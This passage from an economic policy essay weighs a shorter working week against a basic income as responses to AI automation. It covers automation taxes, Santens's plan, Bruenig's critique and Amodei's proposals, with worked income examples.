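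*Can less work be more fair?* (Hollo, Twomey and colleagues, 2016) is a collection on both ideas from the Green Institute, an Australian think tank. In the foreword, the institute supports shorter hours "unambiguously" but calls itself agnostic on basic income. The contributors see the two policies as answers to the same imbalance, in which some people are overworked while others can't get enough hours, but they disagree about priorities. Ben Spies-Butcher, for example, thinks affordable housing and better public health care and education may sometimes matter more than a campaign for basic income.

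The American writer Scott Santens, a long-standing supporter of basic income, has the most detailed recent plan for linking the policies. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, Santens (2026) adopts the automation tax from *The AI Layoff Trap* but rejects its conclusion about basic income. Under his plan, a company that automates could avoid the tax by sharing the gains through a 32-hour week at full pay for its staff, lower prices, or a "Displacement Dividend" for the workers it replaced. The country would also begin moving to public health insurance for everyone.

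The first option fits the theory well. A company that keeps its staff on full pay doesn't reduce spending, so there is no harm for the tax to correct. In the example with ten firms, a firm would owe $540 a week in tax for a layoff but nothing for shortening the week. The plan would therefore give employers a reason to shorten the week, which OpenAI's voluntary pilots don't. Public health insurance would also help, because employers would no longer have to pay for each extra employee's cover.

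Price cuts are a weaker substitute. They leave customers with more money to spend, but they don't replace the wages of workers who lost their jobs. The tax office would also have to work out which price cuts came from automation and which would have happened anyway.

The tax would also be an unreliable source of money for a basic income. Every company that chose the 32-hour week would pay nothing, so the tax would raise less revenue the better the plan worked. A new company that had always run on software would have no staff whose hours it could cut and no displaced workers to compensate. Santens regards revenue as a side effect of such a tax. If so, a basic income would need another source of funding, such as a general tax on profits.

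### Two reforms and one set of gains

The most serious objection to doing both is that they draw on the same gains. Suppose automation raises output per hour by 25% in a country where the average income is $60,000. If everyone keeps working 40 hours and customers buy the extra output, the average income rises to $75,000, and a 20% tax pays for a basic income of $15,000. If everyone moves to 32 hours, the average income stays at $60,000 and the same tax pays for a basic income of $12,000. At 36 hours, it pays for $13,500.

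In the second case, people have taken the whole gain as free time, so the $12,000 has to come entirely out of income that people already had before automation. Employers would face higher hourly wages and perhaps higher taxes on profits within the same few years. A family restaurant that had gained nothing from AI might have to pay both.

However, shorter hours can reduce output, while a basic income mainly moves money between people. The conflict is therefore greatest when employers want every hour that people will work, because an extra day off then means fewer goods and services.

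The conflict is much milder in a real labour surplus. If machines and 32 hours of work already produce everything people will buy, the extra 25% from a fifth day would go unsold, so the average income of $75,000 was never available. The French simulation models an economy of this kind, with idle workers and output that rises with spending, which is largely why the two policies fit together so well in it. The United States had no general labour surplus in late 2026, so combining the policies there would have been more expensive than the simulation suggests.

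Some critics would fund neither a basic income nor a shorter working week. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), the American policy writer Matt Bruenig argues that the answers to inequality and insecurity already exist, however much unemployment AI causes. Most Americans, including children and retired people, have no job, and rich countries already support people without jobs through pensions, unemployment benefits and public services. More productive machines make that support easier to afford. His argument is persuasive for someone who is out of work for a year and could live on a decent unemployment benefit. It is less complete for a country where people expect never to find work again, because most unemployment benefits run out or require people to look for a job.

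A government could also wait and tie its response to what happens. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested something similar. According to *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026), he wants tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs, and wage insurance for people who have to take a worse-paid job. A basic income funded by AI companies or a higher capital gains tax could become necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

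A bill in the US Congress follows similar reasoning but would pay for jobs. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the bill would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. If AI caused mass unemployment, the money would fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Growiec and colleagues think a token tax could reduce inequality temporarily but would lose its effect as automation deepened, because AI software would become abundant and most income would go to the owners of chips and robots.

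Governments have reason to act early, because a shorter week protects fewer people once the layoffs have happened, and a new payment takes time to set up. A government could start with a small basic income that is tied to capital income from the beginning. If 40% of an average income of $60,000 came from capital, a 20% tax on that part would give everyone $4,800 a year. If automation raised capital's share to 90%, the same tax would give everyone $10,800 without a new law, and more if total income had grown. Meanwhile, the government could shorten the working week in steps for as long as there was enough work left to share. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of capital to lobby against such a link, and the owners would have more money for lobbying as the payment rose.
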